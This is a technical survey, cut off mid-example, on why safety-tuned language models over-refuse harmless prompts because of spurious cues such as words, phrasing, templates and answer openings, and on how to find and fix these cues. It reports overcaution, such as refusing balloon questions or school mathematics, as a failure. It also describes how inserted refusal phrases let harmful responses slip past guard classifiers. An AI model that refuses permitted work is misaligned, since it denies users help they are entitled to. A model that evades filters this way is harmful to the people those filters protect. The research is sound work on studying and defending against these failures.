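# Training language models to refuse for the right reasons: finding and penalizing spurious cues

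## Background: how models learn to refuse, and what counts as a wrong reason

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a language model, using example answers or rewards, so that it refuses harmful requests. It generally gets the model to refuse most plainly harmful requests. But the model may refuse for the wrong reason, reacting to a feature of the prompt that merely accompanied harm in the training data. It will then refuse harmless requests that share the feature and may answer harmful ones that lack it. Research on this problem aims to find such features and train models to rely on them less.

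In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 refusals. They then asked it "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" The model refused both. In response to the balloon question, it declined to explain anything that might cause harm or damage, and recommended caution when handling balloons.

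A model that refuses both requests may have tied refusal to "blow up" or to "How do I", or it may refuse nearly everything. We can't tell which from this pair alone, but the model has clearly not learned to use the difference between a house and a balloon, which is the only difference between the requests. Its refusal about the house would pass a safety test, yet it may well have the same cause as its refusal about the balloon.

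A minimal pair is two prompts worded as similarly as possible, one harmful and one harmless. Refusing the harmless one is over-refusal (also called "false refusal" or "exaggerated safety"). A spurious cue (also called a "shortcut" or "refusal trigger") is a feature of the prompt that correlates with refusal in the training data but does not make a request harmful.

### Teaching refusal by example and by reward

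The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts $x$, writes or generates a good answer $y$ to each, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. The loss for one example is

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a harmful prompt, the good answer is a refusal.

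Surprisingly few refusals are enough. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a few hundred, about 3% of the training examples, made a model substantially safer. They also found that too many made it refuse safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. So developers mix refusals with ordinary answers, and the usual way to write the mixture, here in the form that Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, is

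$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{(x_h,\,y_r)\in D_h} \ell(x_h,y_r;\theta) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{(x_b,\,y_a)\in D_b} \ell(x_b,y_a;\theta).$$

The set $D_h$ pairs harmful prompts with refusals, $D_b$ pairs harmless prompts with helpful answers, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At $\alpha = 1$ the second term vanishes, and the loss does not penalize a model for refusing everything. The formula sums over examples instead of averaging, so the sizes of the two sets matter as much as $\alpha$ does. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pools 20,000 ordinary pairs with 1,000 refusals and weights every example equally, so roughly one example in 21 is a refusal.

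The second term is the only part of this loss that discourages over-refusal, and it does so only for prompts like those in $D_b$. If no harmless prompt in the set contains "blow up", the loss does not penalize a model for refusing every prompt that contains the phrase. A large harmless set does not prevent this if it consists of recipes and essay questions.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the model answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable. The grader may be as simple as a rule that checks whether a response is harmful. In a widely used variant, group relative policy optimization, the model samples a group of answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$ and each one gets an advantage,

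$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(x,y_i) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where $R$ is the grader's score and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the version that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out in *DeShortcut-Align*, which deals with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. A score of this kind grades the answer and is silent about the reason for it. If all the answers in a group score the same, every numerator is zero and the reward pushes the model nowhere. Once a model refuses all its harmful training prompts, on whatever basis, the reward on those prompts has nothing more to teach it.

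### Why the easy cue wins

Suppose every harmful prompt in the training set contains a violent word and no harmless prompt does. A model that refuses based on the user's intent and a model that refuses based on the word can then give identical answers on the whole set, with identical loss. Which of the two training produces therefore depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

Machine learning researchers knew this pattern from image classifiers long before chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the examples of networks that detect grass instead of cows, or a metal token instead of pneumonia, and compares the tendency to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) made the idea measurable by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label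 in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers varied the two independently in artificial datasets. When two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available feature even if it was the poorer predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that in real-world datasets, the labels that networks had in effect learned were more available than the true ones.

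These experiments used small networks and image classifiers, so applying their findings to refusal is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, because a network can detect a violent word from a token or two but has to infer intent from the combination of many words.

A model that learns an easy cue first also tends to keep relying on it. Treat refusal as a yes-or-no decision to which the model gives probability $p$. On a harmful prompt the loss is $-\log p$, which pushes the underlying score for refusal up with strength $1-p$. This push is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. So if a word alone has already brought the model to 0.99, any part of the network that could have learned about intent receives a fiftieth of the correction it would have received at the start. This effect is called gradient starvation, and Liu and colleagues use it to explain why their models seemed to learn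 formatting first, then words, and then little more. Their theoretical support for this explanation is a heuristic analysis of a simplified model.

Lu and colleagues describe the spread of refusal from the side of the prompts. Training on a refusal to prompt $x$ changes the probability of the same refusal to another prompt $x'$ roughly as

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x',x),$$

where $K$ measures how similarly the two prompts act on the model's weights. Harmless prompts that look toxic have a high $K$ with toxic ones, and ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes it. Each refusal the model learns therefore spills over on to them.

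### Words, phrasings and formats

Sensitive words are the best-known cue. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) blamed over-refusal on lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to particular words. They suspected that the data Meta used to fine-tune its Llama 2 models contained "killing" mostly in unsafe contexts and seldom in phrases like "kill the lights", but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. Newer models are still sensitive to individual words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight recent open models and found that adding or replacing a single word could change whether a model refused, even when the request stayed the same.

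Request phrasing is harder to notice because it looks innocent, and nobody would think to put it on a list of dangerous words. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "Can you help me" and then requests a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the fakery is objectionable, but the refusal in the training data is paired with the whole prompt, so the model learns to associate "can you help me" and "create a video" with refusal too.

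Formatting can also be a spurious cue. A chat template is the fixed text that software puts around a conversation, with special markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's begins. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that refusal decisions depend too heavily on the last part of the template, between the user's words and the start of the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so only the markers after the request can hold a summary of what the user wrote. The presence of the template is a different kind of cue. It cannot separate harmful from harmless requests in an ordinary chat, where every request comes in the same template. But if the model has seen refusals only inside the template, it may learn to refuse only when the template is there. Without it, the model may answer a harmful request it would otherwise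 have refused, which is the opposite of the error in the balloon example.

The format of the training answers also matters, although it is not a spurious cue in the strict sense because it is not part of the prompt. Many refusals open with the same stock apology. Kim and Kim suspected that a model easily learns to associate such a uniform response with surface features, so they removed the apology and trained a second model on the explanations alone. This model still refused to help with the house, but it gave steps for inflating the balloon.

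### Cues that are partly right

Many spurious cues carry information about harm. A request that contains "bomb" is more likely to be dangerous, and so is one that contains "without getting caught", one of the phrases that Zhang and colleagues found to drive refusals.

A word can be evidence of harm and still be a poor reason to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a hundred is harmful, and that "bomb" is twenty times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. The odds that a request containing the word is harmful are then 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. The word is a good reason to read the rest of the sentence carefully, but about five in six requests containing it are harmless. Now suppose that in the fine-tuning data the word appears only in harmful prompts. Every training prompt containing it is then harmful, so a model that refuses whenever it sees "bomb"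 has learned its data correctly.

When a shortcut is correlated with the true feature, a statistically ideal classifier may also rely on the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore count only the excess as a fault, defining shortcut bias as the model's reliance minus the ideal classifier's. Making a model blind to a word would also remove information it needs. With "kill" hidden, "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" become "How can I ___ a person?" and "How can I ___ a Python process?", and the model has to guess what the user wants to do to the person. The aim is for the model to use the word together with its object and setting.

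Some requests have unclear intent even when a model reads every word in context. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them deserves an answer, but a thief can type the same question. Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse a question about staging a massacre for a TV show, because people could easily disguise real requests as fiction. Whether a fictional setting is a good reason to answer is therefore a policy decision that must be made before anyone can mark a cue as wrong.

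### Measuring both errors

A model can fail by refusing harmless prompts or by answering harmful ones. Neither rate is meaningful without the other, because a model can bring one of them to zero by answering everything or refusing everything. Papers often call the rate of answering harmful prompts the attack success rate, especially when those prompts include attempts to trick the model.

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten types, such as homonyms, figures of speech and questions about fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by minimal edits, and it is the only one of the three to supply such pairs ready-made. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OKTest, a set of 300 safe questions that GPT-4 wrote around a list of sensitive words and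 the researchers then checked by hand. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest, with 80,000 safe prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones, a hard subset of about 1,000, and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts.

Many evaluations count refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This method is easy and roughly accurate, but Röttger and colleagues found that it wrongly recorded a refusal when GPT-4, asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster. Phrase matching also doesn't distinguish full refusal from partial refusal, where the model objects and then answers anyway.

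### Plausible and faithful explanations

Error rates show that a model refuses the balloon question, but not which part of the prompt was responsible. Finding that out requires an explanation, an account of why the model produced a given output. The most common kind is an attribution, which scores each token of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output. These scores are often displayed as a heat map over the text.

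*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. For the refused balloon question, a heat map with "blow up" in bright red is very plausible. But if the model still refuses when "inflate" replaces "blow up", and answers once "How do I" is removed, the map was probably not faithful.

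Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model's reason was good. A faithful explanation of a bad refusal should show the weight on "How do I" or on a template marker, while an unfaithful one can make the same refusal look well founded. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it. A safety reviewer who expects "bomb" to matter and sees it highlighted could be misled in much the same way.

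For this reason they hold that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model and so will fail on some input, which makes it more useful to ask how far one can trust the explanation on a particular model, task or range of inputs. An attribution method might do well on one-line questions about balloons and still mislead on a two-page prompt.

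## Finding candidate cues in the training data and by editing prompts

The cheapest way to look for spurious cues needs no access to a model's internals. It has four steps:

1. Count which features of the training prompts and answers go with refusal.
2. Build minimal pairs around the features that look suspicious.
3. Take harmful training prompts and remove the harm while keeping the rest of the wording.
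4. Measure how often the model refuses the original and edited prompts, before and after safety fine-tuning.

Counting how often a cue appears with each label can show that the cue predicts the labels, but only editing the cue can show that a model relies on it, and only if the edit doesn't change how harmful the request is. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, separate three claims about a suspected cue: that it predicts the labels in a dataset, that a model's decisions correlate with it, and that changing it alone changes the decision. Each claim can be true when the next is false. In one of their datasets, short shell commands were a strong sign of an attack, but the monitor they examined could still tell attacks from honest work among commands of similar length.

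### Counting words and openings

The obvious count is the share of a word's appearances that come with a refusal, $\hat{p}$. Ranking words by $\hat{p}$ works badly, because any word that appears once, in a harmful prompt, gets a perfect score. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test that takes the number of appearances $n$ into account:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

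For refusal data, the natural choice for $p_0$ is the share of refusals in the whole set. If this is 20%, a word that appears once, with a refusal, has $\hat{p}=1$ but a $z$ of only 2. A word that appears 100 times, 45 of them with refusals, has a $z$ of 6.25 and is a much better candidate. With thousands of words, some will score highly by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of words in the vocabulary. For 28,000 words at the 1% level, $z$ has to exceed about 5.

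They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test flagged far more words than a ranking by $\hat{p}$ would have, including "for" and "to". When they gave a trained model single words as input, words with a high $z$ moved it towards the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low $z$. On a second dataset the difference was only about 2 points, so a high $z$ is weak evidence of how much a model uses the word.

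Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the imbalance. Suppose a word is equally common in harmful and harmless prompts, but the people building the dataset discard a fraction $r$ of the harmless prompts that contain it and draw again. As the dataset grows, the harmful share of prompts containing the word approaches $1/(2-r)$, which is two thirds at $r=0.5$.

Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. That is too strict for refusal, where "bomb" is real evidence of harm, so someone still has to decide which of the correlated words are bad reasons to refuse.

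Another score, local mutual information, weights the strength of an association by how often the word $w$ and the label $y$ occur together:

$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the training data of WildGuard, a guard model, which is a separate classifier that screens prompts or responses for harm. The five items most strongly tied to the "safe" label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe examples were mostly questions and harmful ones mostly commands. To test whether guards had learned associations like these, the researchers fed them meaningless strings of words associated with harm. WildGuard flagged more of these strings as the number of such words grew, compared with strings of random words.

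Lists of cue words do not transfer well between datasets. "Can" is associated with safe prompts in WildGuard's data, but *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is a typical opening for unsafe queries in VLGuard, a safety dataset for models that read both images and text. An auditor therefore has to count words in the audited model's own training data.

The training answers need counting too. Kim and Kim, who had already found that removing the stock apology from refusals reduced over-refusal, also deliberately tied the apology to particular words. They used 256 harmful training prompts and five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot"). Each version of the data used one of these words, and only the answers to the about 51 prompts containing it opened with a refusal statement. The other answers just explained what was wrong with the request. They then asked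 each model 50 harmless questions per word.

The model answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" questions when "shoot" was paired with the refusal statement, compared with 88% when no answer contained the statement. The rate fell from 64% to 52% for "steal" and from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions, for "kill". "Money" fell furthest, from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in all four versions where the statement was paired with a different word, so most of that drop was not caused by the pairing with "money". The experiment shows that co-occurrence in the training data can lead the model to refuse harmless questions, though the effect is uneven and only partly specific to the paired word.

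An opening that isn't a refusal can also be a cue. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 71% without the phrase. Any opening shared only by safety answers is therefore worth counting.

### Editing prompts

Researchers can test a cue by changing it and keeping the request the same. They can also remove the harm and keep everything else the same to test whether the model responds to harm.

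XSTest supplies ready-made pairs, but they don't reproduce the phrasing of any particular training set. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to make pairs from one's own harmful prompts. A language model splits each prompt into a frame, an action and an object, then replaces the action and object with harmless ones from a list of ordinary tasks. "Write a tutorial on how to pick a neighbor's lock" might become "Write a tutorial on how to prune an apple tree". If the model being tested refuses the second request, the frame may be the cause, but so may a general tendency to refuse. To help distinguish the two, the test set should also contain harmless prompts with unrelated frames.

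Edits also need controls. A model that samples its answers can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next, so each version needs several tries. Demirkiran and Ernstberger alternated calls with the original and edited inputs, in case the service drifted over time, and included a placebo edit that changed only blank space. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced an unimportant word in the same prompts, which changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. Replacing the suspected word lowered it by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. The most informative control for a training audit is the same model before safety fine-tuning. If it already refused the edited prompts, the fine-tuning data cannot be the cause.

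### Removing the harm and keeping the wording

Xue and colleagues ran the fullest version of this test, and their results also suggest a remedy. They define a "refusal trigger" as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the harmful part is removed. To extract these triggers, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each prompt and then rewrite the prompt, changing only what was necessary to remove the harm. They submitted each rewritten prompt to GPT-4o again and kept it if GPT-4o answered helpfully. Otherwise, they repeated the extraction with a different random seed.

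One of their examples starts from a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The sanitized version asks how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". The two prompts are not quite a minimal pair, because the rewrite also adds words that make the request sound legitimate. Another weakness is that the check relies on GPT-4o's judgement alone, so it discards harmless prompts that GPT-4o over-refuses, which may be the most interesting ones.

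The researchers then had GPT-4o reword each trigger at three distances from the original. A level 1 rewording keeps all the people, things and actions and changes only the phrasing. A level 2 rewording may drop one of these elements, and a level 3 rewording may drop any number. At level 3, the filing cabinet request becomes a question about safely obtaining documents from an office environment.

They ran these prompts through a version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed most of its refusals, which makes it easier to attribute new refusals to the new training. The table gives the percentage of prompts the model refused. "Refusals only" means $\alpha=1$ in the loss from the background section, and "mixed" means $\alpha=0.2$, with generic harmless data included.

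| Prompt | Before training | Refusals only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitized prompt | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Level 1 | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| Level 2 | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Level 3 | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The mixed column is the informative one because a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything. The model refused 71% of harmless requests that shared the wording of its harmful training prompts, and 45% after rewording made the requests less similar to those prompts. Paraphrasing made almost no difference, which suggests that the model was reacting more to the things and actions in the request than to its exact words.

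Some of the decline may come from the prompts themselves. A vague question about obtaining documents is less suspicious than one about getting into a filing cabinet, whatever the model has learned. Xue and colleagues also tested Llama 2, which had already been safety-trained, using a variant of fine-tuning in which each refusal follows a few words of agreement. Before this fine-tuning, the model refused 22% of the sanitized prompts and 3% of the level 3 versions. After mixed training, it refused 67% and 32%. The increase is still larger for the sanitized prompts, which are the closer ones (45 points against 29), but 19 points of the final 35-point gap existed before the fine-tuning.

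Their other test compares prompts inside the model. For a harmless test prompt $q$ and a trigger $t$, they took the model's hidden state $h_l$ (the vector of activations at layer $l$) at the last token and averaged the cosine similarity over the set $L$ of layers from the 15th onwards:

$$s(q,t) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\cos\big(h_l(q),\,h_l(t)\big).$$

They did this for the prompts in Koala, a collection of ordinary chat requests, using Llama 2 trained on refusals alone. For each prompt, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. The prompts that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the prompts it answered were to theirs.

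This fits the idea that refusal spreads from the training prompts to their neighbors, but there is a simpler explanation. By the last token, the later layers may already represent the decision to refuse. The model refuses about 95% of the triggers, so any other prompt it is about to refuse could resemble them for that reason alone. The weight-based similarity measure of Lu and colleagues also supports the idea that refusal spreads, and it seems less open to this objection. They saw some spillover even on normal prompts, where the probability of refusal reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training.

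Sanitized prompts have a further use in checking whether a classifier that reads a model's activations has learned to detect harm or just wording.

### 248 matched examples against 22,000 generic ones

If the trouble is that training pairs harmless wording with refusal, the natural remedy is to pair the same wording with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues used their sanitized prompts as the harmless part of the training mixture. They had 248 of them, and compared the result with training on about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. These are the percentages for the Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning:

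| Benchmark | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts refused* | | | |
| Koala | 5.00 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.00 | 96.00 | 56.00 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.00 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.80 | 99.10 | 5.40 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| *Harmful prompts answered* | | | |
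| SORRY-Bench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

The matched data did much better than Alpaca with about a ninetieth of the examples. But on all five harmless benchmarks, the model refused more than it had before training, and it still refused more than half of the prompts on the two benchmarks made of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These results contradict Xue and colleagues' claim that their method brought refusals below the baseline level. Across their other experiments, only two results are below the model's refusal rate before training.

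The loss in safety depends on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that the model answered rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, which many developers might accept. With reinforcement learning, it rose from 8.22% to 25.33%, and on HEx-PHI from 0.30% to 9.70%. The benefit was that refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench fell from 67% to 18%. Whether that benefit justifies the loss in safety depends on what the model is for.

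Xue and colleagues define the "Avg" column in these tables as the mean of two averages, the refusal rate on harmless prompts and the success rate on harmful ones. In the table for supervised fine-tuning, the figure is their sum instead. The untrained Llama 3 model averages 6.53% and 83.42%, so the mean would be 44.98, but the table lists 89.95. In the table for the other training methods, the same model with the same eight results gets 70.72, because the researchers added all eight percentages and divided by four. That formula gives more weight to the five harmless benchmarks than to the three harmful ones, which favors the matched data. Under reinforcement learning, matched data scores 30.22 and Alpaca scores 45.69, where lower is better. Adding the two averages instead gives 29.51 and 37.69, so matched data still does better, but by about half as much.

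I would worry more about the comparison itself.

The model refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Similarity to a trigger cannot explain this, because arithmetic has little in common with breaking into filing cabinets. Xue and colleagues point out that "drop" and "inject" are dangerous words in one setting and routine in database work, which may explain the SQL result but not the mathematics result. The Alpaca mixture may have been a poor one. Under reinforcement learning with Alpaca, the model refused no mathematics problems.

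A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the matching matters. Xue and colleagues built the harmless training set from the reworded prompts. The model refused 54.56% of Koala with level 2 prompts and 60.34% with level 3 prompts, about as bad as with Alpaca and far above the 21.11% with the original sanitized prompts. Such a steep rise is odd, because level 2 drops at most one detail and the earlier test found that models refuse level 2 prompts nearly as often as the originals. It would be good to see this result repeated before relying on it.

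*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) provides separate evidence that matched examples help. To train a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics, the researchers added pairs of closely related prompts, one harmful and one harmless, to its training data. On 1,539 new pairs, refusal of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The training sets they compared also differed in other ways, so the pairs may not account for all of the change.

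Sanitized training prompts can also introduce a new cue. If many of them contain "legally" and none of the harmful prompts do, a model could learn to answer any prompt that contains the word. It makes sense to repeat the count from the first step on the finished mixture to check for such words.

Finally, Xue and colleagues detect refusals by matching stock phrases, on both harmful and harmless prompts. A harmful prompt counts as answered whenever no such phrase appears, even if the answer is useless. Using a language model as the judge helps, but spurious cues can influence judges too. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording alone could shift the preferences of such judges by up to 98%. Kim and Kim compared their judge with human ratings and found high agreement. An audit should include a similar check.

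### Two audits that began with a count

The clearest imbalance in this literature is in the training data of guard models. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) counts the labels in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". The likely reason is that dataset builders often get harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without safety training. But a response can contain both a refusal and harmful material, and a guard trained on this data has seen almost no examples of that.

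To test whether guards use the shortcut, the researchers inserted refusal phrases into harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. As controls, they inserted other sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." At least one of three refusal phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.72% of the harmful responses, compared with 0.71% for the three controls. WildGuard had correctly labeled 67.38% of the responses as harmful before the insertions, so the refusal phrases reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. A harmful response that also contains refusal language may get past such a filter.

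The insertions show that the guard relies on the cue, but the evidence that the training data caused this is weaker because it comes from comparing different guards. Two guards trained on data from Aegis2, whose builders had added 5,200 more varied safe responses, changed their verdicts on about 5% of the harmful responses, close to their rates with the control sentences. These guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain one guard on a balanced version of its own data. They did find that switching off a small set of components inside each guard, which requires no retraining, reduced the average rate of changed verdicts over seven guards from 16.39% to 3.44%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

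Chen and colleagues counted the opening words of the queries in the VLGuard dataset. "What" opened more than 80% of the safe queries, while "share" appeared only in unsafe ones. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that reads images and text, on this data. Rewriting harmless queries to begin with "Share" raised the fine-tuned model's refusal rate from 4.48% to 91.76%. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 0.36% of the queries with either wording, so the fine-tuning caused the increase.

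Turning a question into a command changes more than one word, so the researchers also tried replacing only "Share" with a blank. The probability of refusal fell, which ties the effect to the word itself. The model also associates some wording with safety, so some harmful requests get through when they are worded like the safe training queries.

Their remedy was to stop training on refusals. One of the methods they tried, representation misdirection for unlearning, pushes the model's internal representation of unsafe inputs towards a random vector, so there are no refusal labels for the model to associate with particular words. The model then refused 7.56% of the rewritten harmless queries, and its accuracy on four tests of ordinary image questions fell by less than two points. However, it gave irrelevant answers to 94% of unsafe queries and refused only 5%. The irrelevant answers keep dangerous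 content from users but don't explain why their requests weren't met.

### Cues that nobody listed

Someone has to suspect something before running any of these tests. Chen and colleagues found "share" because they decided to look at opening words, and Feng and colleagues found the refusal phrases because they compared refusal labels with harm labels. Counting single words covers the whole vocabulary but misses word order, position in the prompt and combinations of words. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million possible pairs, and most will be too rare in a safety dataset for any test to detect. When the training data is secret, people outside the company can't count words at all and can only test edits based on guesses.

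Those guesses can be poor. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 words by hand, in six categories, that they expected to make a model more willing to answer. No category lowered refusal, and one raised it. When they scanned more than 70,000 words using a measurement taken inside the model, they found a kind of word they had not thought to try that did lower refusal. Attribution methods can also suggest cues that nobody had listed. An auditor who has only counted cues in the training data and edited prompts should publish the list of cues tested with the result, because a model that passes may still depend on a cue that wasn't tested.

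## Locating the words that drive a refusal

Attribution methods score the tokens in a refused prompt, and the highest-scoring tokens are the candidate cues. Different methods often identify different cues in the same prompt, and some of their errors can be predicted by hand calculation.

### Choosing the number to explain

An attribution method needs a single number that rises as the model gets closer to refusing. The share of sampled answers that are refusals is hard to use for this because it has no gradient and is close to zero for most harmless prompts. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) needed the probability of refusal to search for harmless prompts that models refuse, but sampling gave numerically unstable estimates of it.

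It is simpler to compare two ways of starting the answer:

$$F(x) = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x).$$

Here $r$ is a refusal opening, such as "I can't", and $c$ is a compliant one. At $F=0$ the two are equally likely, and at $F=3$ the refusal is about 20 times as likely as the compliant opening. If each opening is a single token, $F$ is also the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the openings are longer, both should have the same number of tokens, because every extra token lowers the log-probability.

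The subtraction is needed because $\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)$ alone goes up with anything that makes the model more likely to begin a sentence with "I". Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use the same kind of difference to study wrong answers from small open models. They find the first token at which an answer goes wrong and contrast it with a token that would have led to a correct answer. A refusal may not diverge from a helpful reply at the first token. "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd use a hand pump", so the tokens to compare are the ones right after "I".

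Tan and colleagues found usable pairs for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, mostly because they couldn't find a valid contrast token for the others. Pairs should be easier to find for refusals, which start in more uniform ways. When Tan and colleagues tried other contrast tokens on 12 failures, an average of about 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same, so about a quarter of the list depended on the choice of contrast token, which a heat map doesn't show.

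### Four ways to score a token

The model turns each token $i$ into a vector $e_i$, its embedding. Gradient times input multiplies this vector by the slope of $F$ at the prompt as written:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}.$$

Gradient attribution takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Its typical error is saturation. If the prompt contains more than enough to trigger a refusal, a small change to any one word makes almost no difference, so important words score near zero.

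Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline $e'$, often all zeros, to the real prompt:

$$a_i = (e_i - e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e' + \alpha(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps, each of which takes as much compute as one run of gradient times input. The scores should add up to $F(e)-F(e')$, which gives a quick check that there are enough steps. One weakness of the method is that the result depends on the baseline. Another is that the line passes through intermediate embeddings that never occur in real text, where the model's behavior may mean little.

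Token removal, or feature ablation, needs no gradients. It deletes or masks one token at a time and records the change:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i}).$$

A prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ forward passes. When either of two words is enough to cause the refusal, this method misses both, because removing one leaves the other in place. The edited prompt may also be ungrammatical or ask for something else. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), which applied a related method to five XSTest prompts, gives "love" as an example of a neutral replacement for "kill". In a question about killing a Python process, that replacement would remove the violent word but also most of the question's meaning.

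Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with backup causes by measuring what a token adds to every possible subset $S$ of the other tokens:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the full set of tokens. The exact calculation needs $2^n$ evaluations for $n$ tokens, which is 32 for five tokens and more than a million for 20. Tools such as SHAP therefore estimate it from samples. The estimates are noisy, and most of the subsets are incoherent text.

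All of these methods require a decision about how to handle special tokens. The marker at the start of a text often gets a very high score because models tend to concentrate attention on it, so Tan and colleagues leave such tokens out when they scale their heat maps. An auditor of refusals should list them separately instead, because the chat template can itself be a cue.

### A five-word example

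Take the harmless prompt "Kill weeds without using poison", and suppose for illustration that the model computes

$$F = -2 + 6\min(1,\,2k+p) - w.$$

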